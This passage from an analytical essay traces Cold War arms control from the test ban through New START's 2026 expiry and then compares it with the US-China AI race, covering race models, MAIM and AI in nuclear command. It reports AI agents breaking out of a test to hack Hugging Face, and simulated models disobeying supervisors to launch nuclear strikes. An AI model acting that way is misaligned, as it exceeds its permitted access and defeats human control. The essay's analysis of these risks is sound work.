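The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that it was largely about Germany. Moscow feared a West German bomb, which would be harder to build without open-air tests. In return, the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. McNamara told the Senate that the treaty could even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. Most American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. The treaty greatly reduced fallout and may have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons,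 but it was not meant to stop the two main rivals from improving their own.

### Frozen launchers and free warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based and submarine missiles. The Soviet Union could have 1,618 ICBM launchers, over 500 more than the United States. Cameron gives the ceilings for submarine launchers as 740 Soviet and 656 American, or 950 and 710 if each side scrapped older launchers.

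Nixon accepted the lower numbers partly because he had little to bargain with. The Vietnam War had turned many in Congress against new weapons, and his missile defence had survived in the Senate by one vote. The agreement also set no limit on MIRVs, in which the Americans were ahead, and it counted a launcher as one whether its missile carried one warhead or ten.

Both sides could check the agreement by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The treaty therefore limited silos and submarines, and the competition moved to warheads.

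The number of American strategic warheads more than doubled between 1969 and 1979, and the Soviet total rose from roughly 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. Putting multiple warheads on each missile also increased the advantage of striking first, so the race continued in the form the agreement's supporters had most reason to fear. The strategist Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued over numbers of weapons and neglected accuracy, speed and warheads per target.

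The two governments had a chance to ban MIRVs before the Soviet Union had any. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, but demanded inspections on Soviet soil that Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union instead proposed a ban on making and deploying MIRVs that still allowed testing, which would have let its engineers catch up. Neither proposal was a serious attempt to reach agreement. A ban on flight tests alone would have needed no inspectors, since each side already tracked the other's missile tests, although the Americans had already tested enough to keep a lead under such a ban. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

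Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, supported SALT I on the understanding that new weapons would follow, and the administration pressed ahead with the Trident submarine missile, the B-1 bomber and studies for the MX missile. In Cameron's account, the administration used new weapons to reassure allies as well as to satisfy hawks, because allies who doubted that America would fight for them might build their own bombs, and it used treaties to calm relations with Moscow. If he is right, ending the race was never the main purpose of SALT I, so the treaty's failure to end it is weak evidence that no treaty could have.

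### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stock destroyed, without waiting for any other country to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans developing, making or storing such weapons but has no inspection system.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian research centres. The institutes and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the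 institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

This episode is the strongest evidence in the table against the idea that a good example is enough. Nixon gave up biological weapons that his advisers thought the country could do without because it had nuclear weapons. He sacrificed little, so the gesture may have impressed Moscow less. Verification was also unusually hard, because a plant that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines, whereas a missile silo is easy to recognize. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They had no way to learn otherwise without inspections.

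### From a halt in testing to real cuts

In the summer of 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan refused, and his officials said that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests and that the United States had to keep testing to keep its weapons reliable and modern. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times before ending it in February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests while it was in force.

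The moratorium did change Soviet habits of secrecy. In July 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In September the Soviet Union agreed at a conference in Stockholm to let foreign inspectors visit military exercises on its territory.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in December 1987. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846, more than twice as many as the United States. American inspectors watched the gates of the factory at Votkinsk around the clock, because it had made the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted ICBM with a similar first stage.

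START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and, unlike SALT I, also limited warheads, to 6,000 under its counting rules. Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and check that it carried no more warheads than its owner had declared.

The fastest cuts came without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them. It would also remove tactical weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later and added a one-year halt to testing. The administration wanted to secure thousands of small, portable weapons before the Soviet state fell apart, and negotiating a treaty would have taken years.

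### Was American restraint returned?

In a 2021 study for the National Institute for Public Policy, Trachtenberg and colleagues dispute what they call the "inaction-inaction" idea, that other countries will hold back if the United States does. They report finding no empirical evidence for it.

Their main example is the ABM Treaty. The Soviet offensive build-up continued on a huge scale after it was signed, although supporters had predicted that the treaty would remove Moscow's reason to build more missiles. Herbert Scoville, an arms control official, wrote in 1972 that the Russians would have "little excuse" for more ICBM sites, and Kissinger told the Senate much the same. The study also cites General Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet official who worked on arms control. According to William Odom, Detinov's comments implied that the treaty left Moscow with considerably more offensive weapons than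 it would otherwise have had. One possible reason is that Moscow could spend on missiles what it would have spent on a race in defences.

Many of the former American officials interviewed for the study by Trachtenberg and colleagues cited Harold Brown's 1979 remark to a congressional committee, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The study finds the same pattern before 1914, when Britain reduced its battleship programme in 1906 and 1907 and Germany increased its own both times. It also finds the pattern after the Cold War. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, but France, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested later. The State Department has concluded that Russia has carried out experiments with a nuclear yield and has not kept all its promises of 1991.

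The ABM example is weak evidence about restraint, because the United States was not holding back in the 1970s. It gave up a defence that few experts expected to work while adding thousands of warheads to its missiles. A Soviet planner comparing forces would have noticed the new warheads before the abandoned defence. The agreed limits on defences mostly held. Moscow never built a nationwide system, though it broke the treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. It admitted the violation in 1989 and then took the radar down.

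Brown was talking about spending, and he said it while asking Congress for money. American strategic budgets had fallen while Soviet ones rose, as Wohlstetter showed. But in 1983 the CIA told Congress that it had overestimated recent growth in Soviet military spending, which had risen by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, and that weapons purchases had hardly risen at all. The slowdown may have had nothing to do with American policy, but the best-known summary of Soviet behaviour was already out of date when Brown gave it.

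The later cases are mixed. By outside estimates, Russia's stock of short-range weapons fell from well over 10,000 in 1991 to fewer than 2,000, so it matched most of Bush's cuts even if it broke some promises. The Soviet Union's last acknowledged nuclear test was in 1990. France and China stopped testing in 1996 and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. India and Pakistan were more concerned with each other than with the United States.

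Trachtenberg and colleagues also treat similar events differently. They attribute the fall in Russian weapon numbers in the 1990s to old missiles and a collapsing economy, not American restraint. But when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and Russia still signed a treaty to reduce deployed warheads, they count this as evidence that American missile defence does not provoke Moscow. Their explanation for the 1990s could also apply to 2002, when Russia was still poor and its missiles were still old. In 2018 President Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as his answer to the American withdrawal. Trachtenberg and colleagues reply that Russia had begun new offensive programmes well before 2002, though they also quote Podvig's view that American missile defence led Moscow to start or resume several projects.

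Despite their number, the interviews add limited evidence, because American officials are poor witnesses to Soviet motives. Even so, several of the officials named the INF Treaty and START as useful. According to the study, the INF Treaty came about because NATO had deployed American missiles beforehand.

The institute's evidence refutes the claim that rivals automatically copy American restraint, but it does not show that they reject bargains. As one would expect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of the cuts that lasted were conditional. Each side could see what the other was doing and stop cutting if the other cheated.

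### Why the direction changed after 1985

For almost 40 years, agreements redirected the arms race without reversing it. Then, within six years, the two governments abolished one class of missiles and agreed to reduce the rest.

Economic strain gave a Soviet leader a good reason to stop the arms buildup, but did not force him to. Military spending weighed heavily on the economy, and the price of oil, the country's main export, collapsed in 1986. But the burden had been heavy for many years, and Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country between Brezhnev and Gorbachev, kept building weapons in much the same economy.

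Others credit American pressure. Trachtenberg and colleagues argue that Reagan's missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), convinced Moscow that it could not compete and pushed it into reforms that helped bring down the Soviet state. The timing of the arms agreements does not fit this explanation well. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to abolish all their ballistic missiles, but the talks broke down because Reagan rejected Gorbachev's demand that SDI be confined to the laboratory. Progress came after Gorbachev stopped insisting on that limit. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, argued in Moscow that SDI would never work and should not hold up cuts. Two weeks later Gorbachev offered a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles.

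There is a stronger case that the American missiles in Europe helped produce an agreement. In 1979 NATO decided to answer the Soviet SS-20 with new missiles while offering to negotiate, and in 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. Moscow refused, and walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in 1983. It accepted roughly the same terms four years later. Moscow would have had little reason to give up the SS-20 without the American missiles, but they had been in place for more than three years before a Soviet leader was willing to trade.

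Reagan had also changed before Gorbachev took power. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the common interests of ordinary Americans and Russians, and within a year the two governments had agreed to reopen talks. Cameron thinks that protests in America and Western Europe played a role in this change. The Nuclear Freeze movement, which wanted both sides to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, had drawn hundreds of thousands of people to Central Park in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year. Protests could not have had the same effect in Moscow, where the state did not tolerate such movements.

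Gorbachev was the most important single cause of the INF Treaty. He gave up the demand for equality on every measure, accepted terms that required larger cuts from his side, and let inspectors into factories that had been secret for decades. He also overcame the generals and arms-industry managers whom Brezhnev had been unwilling to disappoint. When a young West German landed a small plane beside Red Square in May 1987, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister and many senior officers. He still needed an American president who was willing to sign, and Reagan's record as a hawk helped win support for the treaty, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5.

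Inspection was more a condition of the agreements than a cause of them. American officials had demanded it for decades, knowing that Soviet leaders would refuse. When Soviet leaders accepted it, some of those officials grew less keen, because Soviet inspectors would have the same rights at American plants. In 1987 the United States dropped its demand to inspect any site at any time. The obstacle to inspection had been political, and it eased when Soviet leaders stopped treating secrecy as a form of protection.

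For most of the weapons, then, political change came before the deep cuts. The American stockpile shrank by less than a fifth between 1986 and 1991, and by more than two-fifths in the next nine years, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The main exception is the INF Treaty, which the two leaders signed while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan and the Berlin Wall was still standing. Its inspections gave each side practice in trusting commitments it could verify.

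### After the last treaty

The treaty framework built between 1972 and 1991 has since broken down. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, left the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, signed in 2010, was the last limit on the two largest arsenals, and it expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Advance.hr's *Kremlj traži hitne nuklearne pregovore* (2026).

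Moscow had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did too. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published six months after the expiry, the Americans were not interested and wanted a better agreement that included China. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Formal talks did not follow, and in late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

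China is the main new difficulty for arms control. Outside estimates put its arsenal at around 300 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2025, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. This is still far below the American and Russian totals, which is why Beijing has always refused three-way reductions.

A third nuclear power also makes parity harder to reach. Suppose Russia insists on as many warheads as the United States, and the United States insists on as many as Russia and China combined, as some American strategists would like. Both demands can be met only if China has no warheads. Otherwise, either Russia or the United States must accept fewer than it wants, or both must keep building.

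On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, the first such meeting of the three countries' leaders. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces their declaration, which has four short points. The last reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It gives no timetable and does not mention limits on arsenals. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, calls the reaffirmation positive but adds, "We need much more than rhetoric."

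Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and two years later they signed the INF Treaty. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022, but Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) set a more useful standard. It said it would be significant if the leaders committed to talks among diplomatic, political and military experts and gave clear orders to begin them. The declaration includes a commitment to a dialogue, but no such orders.

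There were small signs of movement. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. But that morning Trump had told Fox News that when the Chinese are asked to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. He said a country needs only "about ten", but that giving up so many would still be hard for him.

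Russian officials have since sent different signals. The day after the summit, the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or among all three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). On 25 November Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would keep working on the subjects the leaders had discussed, and Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026) adds that these could include nuclear risks. All three countries are modernising their nuclear forces, and for the first time since 1972 there is no treaty or negotiation to restrain the two with the largest arsenals from another build-up.

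## Comparing the AI competition with the nuclear race

Politicians and company leaders often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as an arms race between the United States and China. They see the prize as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task, or superintelligence, which would be far better. Some expect that the first country to build either would dominate the rest. Many researchers also fear that a careless winner would lose control of its system, a danger with no close parallel in the nuclear race. Several scholars have modelled races in which competitors gain speed by giving up safety.

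### When haste costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

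In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on the hostility between the teams, called enmity. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1 and as good as winning when enmity is 0.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.0 and team B has 0.6, both teams know this, and enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.5, and B can beat it with a safety level just under 0.1. B would then have almost a 10 percent chance of success, which it prefers to the nothing it gets if A wins. A can rule this out only by cutting its own safety to 0.4, which raises its score to 0.6, the most B can reach. A wins the race, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. If A's lead were 0.1, it would have to cut its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90 percent. In general:

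Winner's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If enmity is one half, the same lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent.

Teams may know less than this about each other. The table shows results from the model's formulas for teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
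|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Only its own | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% | 75% |

The risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. Cutting safety then raises a team's chance of winning only slightly, and it may cause a disaster in a race the team would have won anyway. By contrast, a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to do so to stay ahead.

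This result is hard to reconcile with the Cold War, when ignorance led to belief in a missile gap and satellites made the first treaties possible. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. On balance, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, except where a small lead almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that kind of race, since in their model the smallest lead always wins.

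Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a trailing state that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises a further result, that spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

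People seem to behave much as the models suggest. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This suggests that people take such risks partly because of their position in the race and not only because they like risk, although a game between individuals is weak evidence about governments.

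Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies moving from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4 percent. Each company gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger, because a catastrophe would hit all of them. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions.

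Gan finds that forcing every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so this helps the industry much less than a common rule would. Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their discoveries immediately, since nobody could then get ahead, but real companies publish late and keep much to themselves. Knowing how strong a rival is without sharing its discoveries can make a race worse.

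### The case that racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises that usually motivate a race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. A government that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has reason to attack the rival's data centres first. A technology able to overpower a great power's armed forces would also threaten its builder if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in command of it could overpower American democracy.

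They see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be very hard with a project of this size. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any lead that could be used to work on safety.

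Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. On these scores, holding back is better once the chance that the other side does the same exceeds one in nine. They therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

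The threshold is low because being left behind is only one point worse than a race in their table, on the grounds that a race could end in war or loss of control for both countries. People who want to race usually think being left behind would be far worse, which would raise the threshold.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of this themselves. Suppose the US government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will accept the 10 percent risk. It would make the opposite choice if an agreement lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

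In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The paper lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race would raise several risks, including nuclear war. It also lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. That might require a very large lead, and rivals could steal or sabotage the winner's system.

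With these numbers, a cautious government would still race, because racing loses it nothing if the rival holds back and gains it a point if the rival races. The conclusion therefore depends on the paper's further claims that restraint makes the rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own. The paper also explains why a race would hurt safety research even if nobody cut its budget. If progress runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less about each one.

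### The case for staying ahead

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). Supporters of this goal fear that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, at home and abroad.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would help with safety because it "gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In his view, the leader could use part of its lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

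The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. In the model, a team with a lead of 0.4 can be four times as careful as a team with a lead of 0.1. If the leader slows down and its rival does not, a fairly safe lead may become a dangerous tie.

However, the leader has to keep its lead and then choose to use it for safety work. Soviet spies followed the Manhattan Project closely, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes, in a paper that Hatz reviews, that rival AI teams would likewise stay close behind and leave little time for such work. The nuclear race is also a discouraging precedent for how a leader would use its lead, since the United States kept building weapons throughout the 1950s while it was far ahead. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. They also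 think Aschenbrenner gave too little attention to the chance that China would attack before the United States finished.

### The case for deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, any government that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike the data centres. This expectation is meant to deter every government from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that such threats cost less than a race and are less likely to fail.

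The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM is harder to make work because it must deter governments from building something, rather than from using weapons they already have. Rivals must therefore agree on how much progress is too much and detect it in time. Better chips and programs would also gradually let countries do the same work in smaller, more scattered data centres, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect MAIM to delay superintelligence at best.

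Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry about escalation. If AI companies become hard to hack, missiles will be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was about to succeed there. American intelligence once overestimated the number of Soviet missiles more than fortyfold, and missiles are much easier to recognise than a half-trained AI system. Still, they do not reject MAIM, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot tell which risk is greater.

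### The case that the analogy misleads

Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She finds that most scholars would not call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, makes this argument. But he and the defence analyst Paul Scharre both see possible arms races in particular military uses of AI. Scharre and his co-author Megan Lamberth would limit specific military capabilities where both sides would want a limit and could check compliance.

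The wrong analogy could do harm, because anyone who thinks of AI as a bomb will look for a single finish line, a government project and something to count, and AI may have none of these. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that failures and differences are instructive too. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it would have preserved an American advantage, and China could likewise see an AI treaty that froze the present ranking as preserving an American advantage.

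### Point by point

| | Nuclear weapons, 1945–91 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments and their contractors | Private companies that compete with one another |
| Civilian use | Power stations, mostly separate from the weapons | The same system can write software, do research or help plan an attack |
| What outsiders can see | Silos, submarines and tests | Large data centres, but not what the AI in them can do |
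| What would be enough | Forces able to survive an attack and retaliate | No agreed level |
| Danger to the builder without a war | Accidents and fallout | Loss of control, which could affect everyone |
| Speed | A new missile took years | New models appear every few months |

Because AI is privately owned, companies as well as governments would have to show restraint. Nixon and Brezhnev could freeze the number of missile launchers because their governments owned them. An American president who wanted to slow AI down would first have to impose limits on several companies that profit from developing it quickly.

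Civilian use of a technology makes limits on it harder to check and more damaging to the economy. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when outsiders can tell a technology's military version from its civilian one and the economy does not depend on the technology. Ordinary AI meets neither condition, much as biological weapons failed to meet the first. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on it. But companies may reach superintelligence by improving products they already sell, and then there would be no clear point at which a commercial project became a forbidden one.

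AI systems are also harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. The Soviet SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can distinguish a banned AI system from a permitted one in this way. Researchers can examine the inner workings of a system, but their methods don't yet give answers that all experts would accept. Satellites can count data centres as they counted silos, but an AI system's abilities are harder to judge, much like the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which American analysts misjudged for a decade.

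A nuclear power could stop adding warheads once its submarines could survive any attack, even if its rival kept building, though countries often built more anyway. An advantage in AI depends on the gap between rivals, so no fixed level of capability makes a country safe. But if AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, a country with a secure nuclear force can already protect its independence, and coming second in AI would reduce its wealth and influence but not threaten its survival. The argument for racing therefore depends heavily on whether AI can overcome nuclear deterrence.

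The danger superintelligence poses to its builder could in principle make restraint easier than it was with nuclear weapons. A government convinced that superintelligence would escape control would have no reason to build it, whatever its rival did. Before the first atomic test, some physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, who had warned of German bombs in 1942, as saying that Nazi slavery would be better than risking "the final curtain on mankind". The physicists calculated that the atmosphere would not burn. Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence in the same way, so each side can adopt whatever view of the risk suits it.

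Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, and point to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Although the agents were far from superintelligent and OpenAI remained in control of its systems as a whole, nothing comparable has ever happened with a nuclear warhead.

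AI develops faster than nuclear weapons did, which makes every other difference harder to deal with. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, and MIRVs went from flight tests to deployment during them. AI negotiations of that length would outlast several generations of the technology.

### AI and nuclear stability

The two competitions are also directly linked, because AI could affect whether nuclear forces survive an attack. Satellites, undersea sensors and intercepted signals produce far more data than people can search. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could use this data to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, on which second-strike capability largely depends. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods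 and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

Simple arithmetic supports Fearon up to a point. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an enemy has the same independent chance of finding and sinking each one.

| Chance of sinking each submarine | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 10% |

An American submarine with Poseidon missiles carried about 160 warheads in the 1970s, so even one survivor would be terrible for the attacker. The attacker would therefore need a nearly perfect success rate. But the chances of finding each submarine would probably not be independent, because a single breakthrough could expose them all at once, and their owner might not know about it until too late. A government that merely suspected a breakthrough could put its forces on higher alert, as the superpowers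 did when they feared for their silos.

AI might also become part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Pentagon is building a command network that uses AI to sort information and speed up commanders' decisions, and Fujimoto and Benz note plans to link nuclear command and communications to that network. They also describe 2024 experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later test of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor and launched nuclear strikes. These were simulations with models that companies have since replaced, and no government has said it would let such a model launch weapons.

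Several countries have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would do so and cite the Soviet Perimeter system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", as a precedent. The precedent is weak because Perimeter was probably always under human control.

A more likely danger is that people keep the final decision but have less time to make it and rely on AI for the facts. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that Cold War proxy crises were contained partly because leaders had hours to decide. Officers had reason to doubt their equipment in 1979 and 1983, but they would have less reason to doubt AI that was usually right. AI could also help by checking warnings against more sources, and Rendall and colleagues mention that it might make some nuclear forces easier to protect.

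### How much of a race it is

American leaders talk as if they were racing. In September 2026, President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.). On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi.

American policy has been less consistent. The government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. In the 1950s the United States would not have sold the Soviet Union equipment for enriching uranium. The government tightened the rules again in November 2026. It now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Controls that loosen and tighten within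 a year look more like trade policy under competing pressures than a race for survival.

Evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is thin. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, concluded that neither China's rhetoric nor its investment supported the claim, and that the people who constructed and promoted the story were almost all associated with the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies let anyone download their models. These conditions are unlike those at Los Alamos. But China keeps many of its plans secret, and public behaviour is poor evidence of what a government would do if it thought its rival was close to success.

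The best Chinese models that anyone can download are some months behind the strongest American ones, whereas the first Soviet atomic test came four years after the first American one. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that a close contest is the most dangerous kind, but only if the competitors believe that the winner takes everything. The clearest race now is between companies, which compete for customers and investors and gain from being first. The American and Chinese governments are competing for technological advantage, but so far neither has behaved as though its survival depended on reaching superintelligence first.

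### Nuclear findings that carry over

The most obvious parallel is mistaken fear, as in the German bomb scare and the missile gap. An American government could likewise race against a Chinese project that has not started. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that believing in such a project could bring it about, because Beijing would have to take an American race seriously. Khrushchev's boasts similarly pushed the United States to build more missiles.

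Measures of AI leave even more room for alarm than throw-weight and warhead counts did. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often miss what they are meant to measure. An American official can feel ahead when comparing the best models and behind when looking at drone factories. A Chinese official can feel ahead on downloadable models and behind on access to chips. A government that insists on leading by every measure will therefore never feel that it has caught up.

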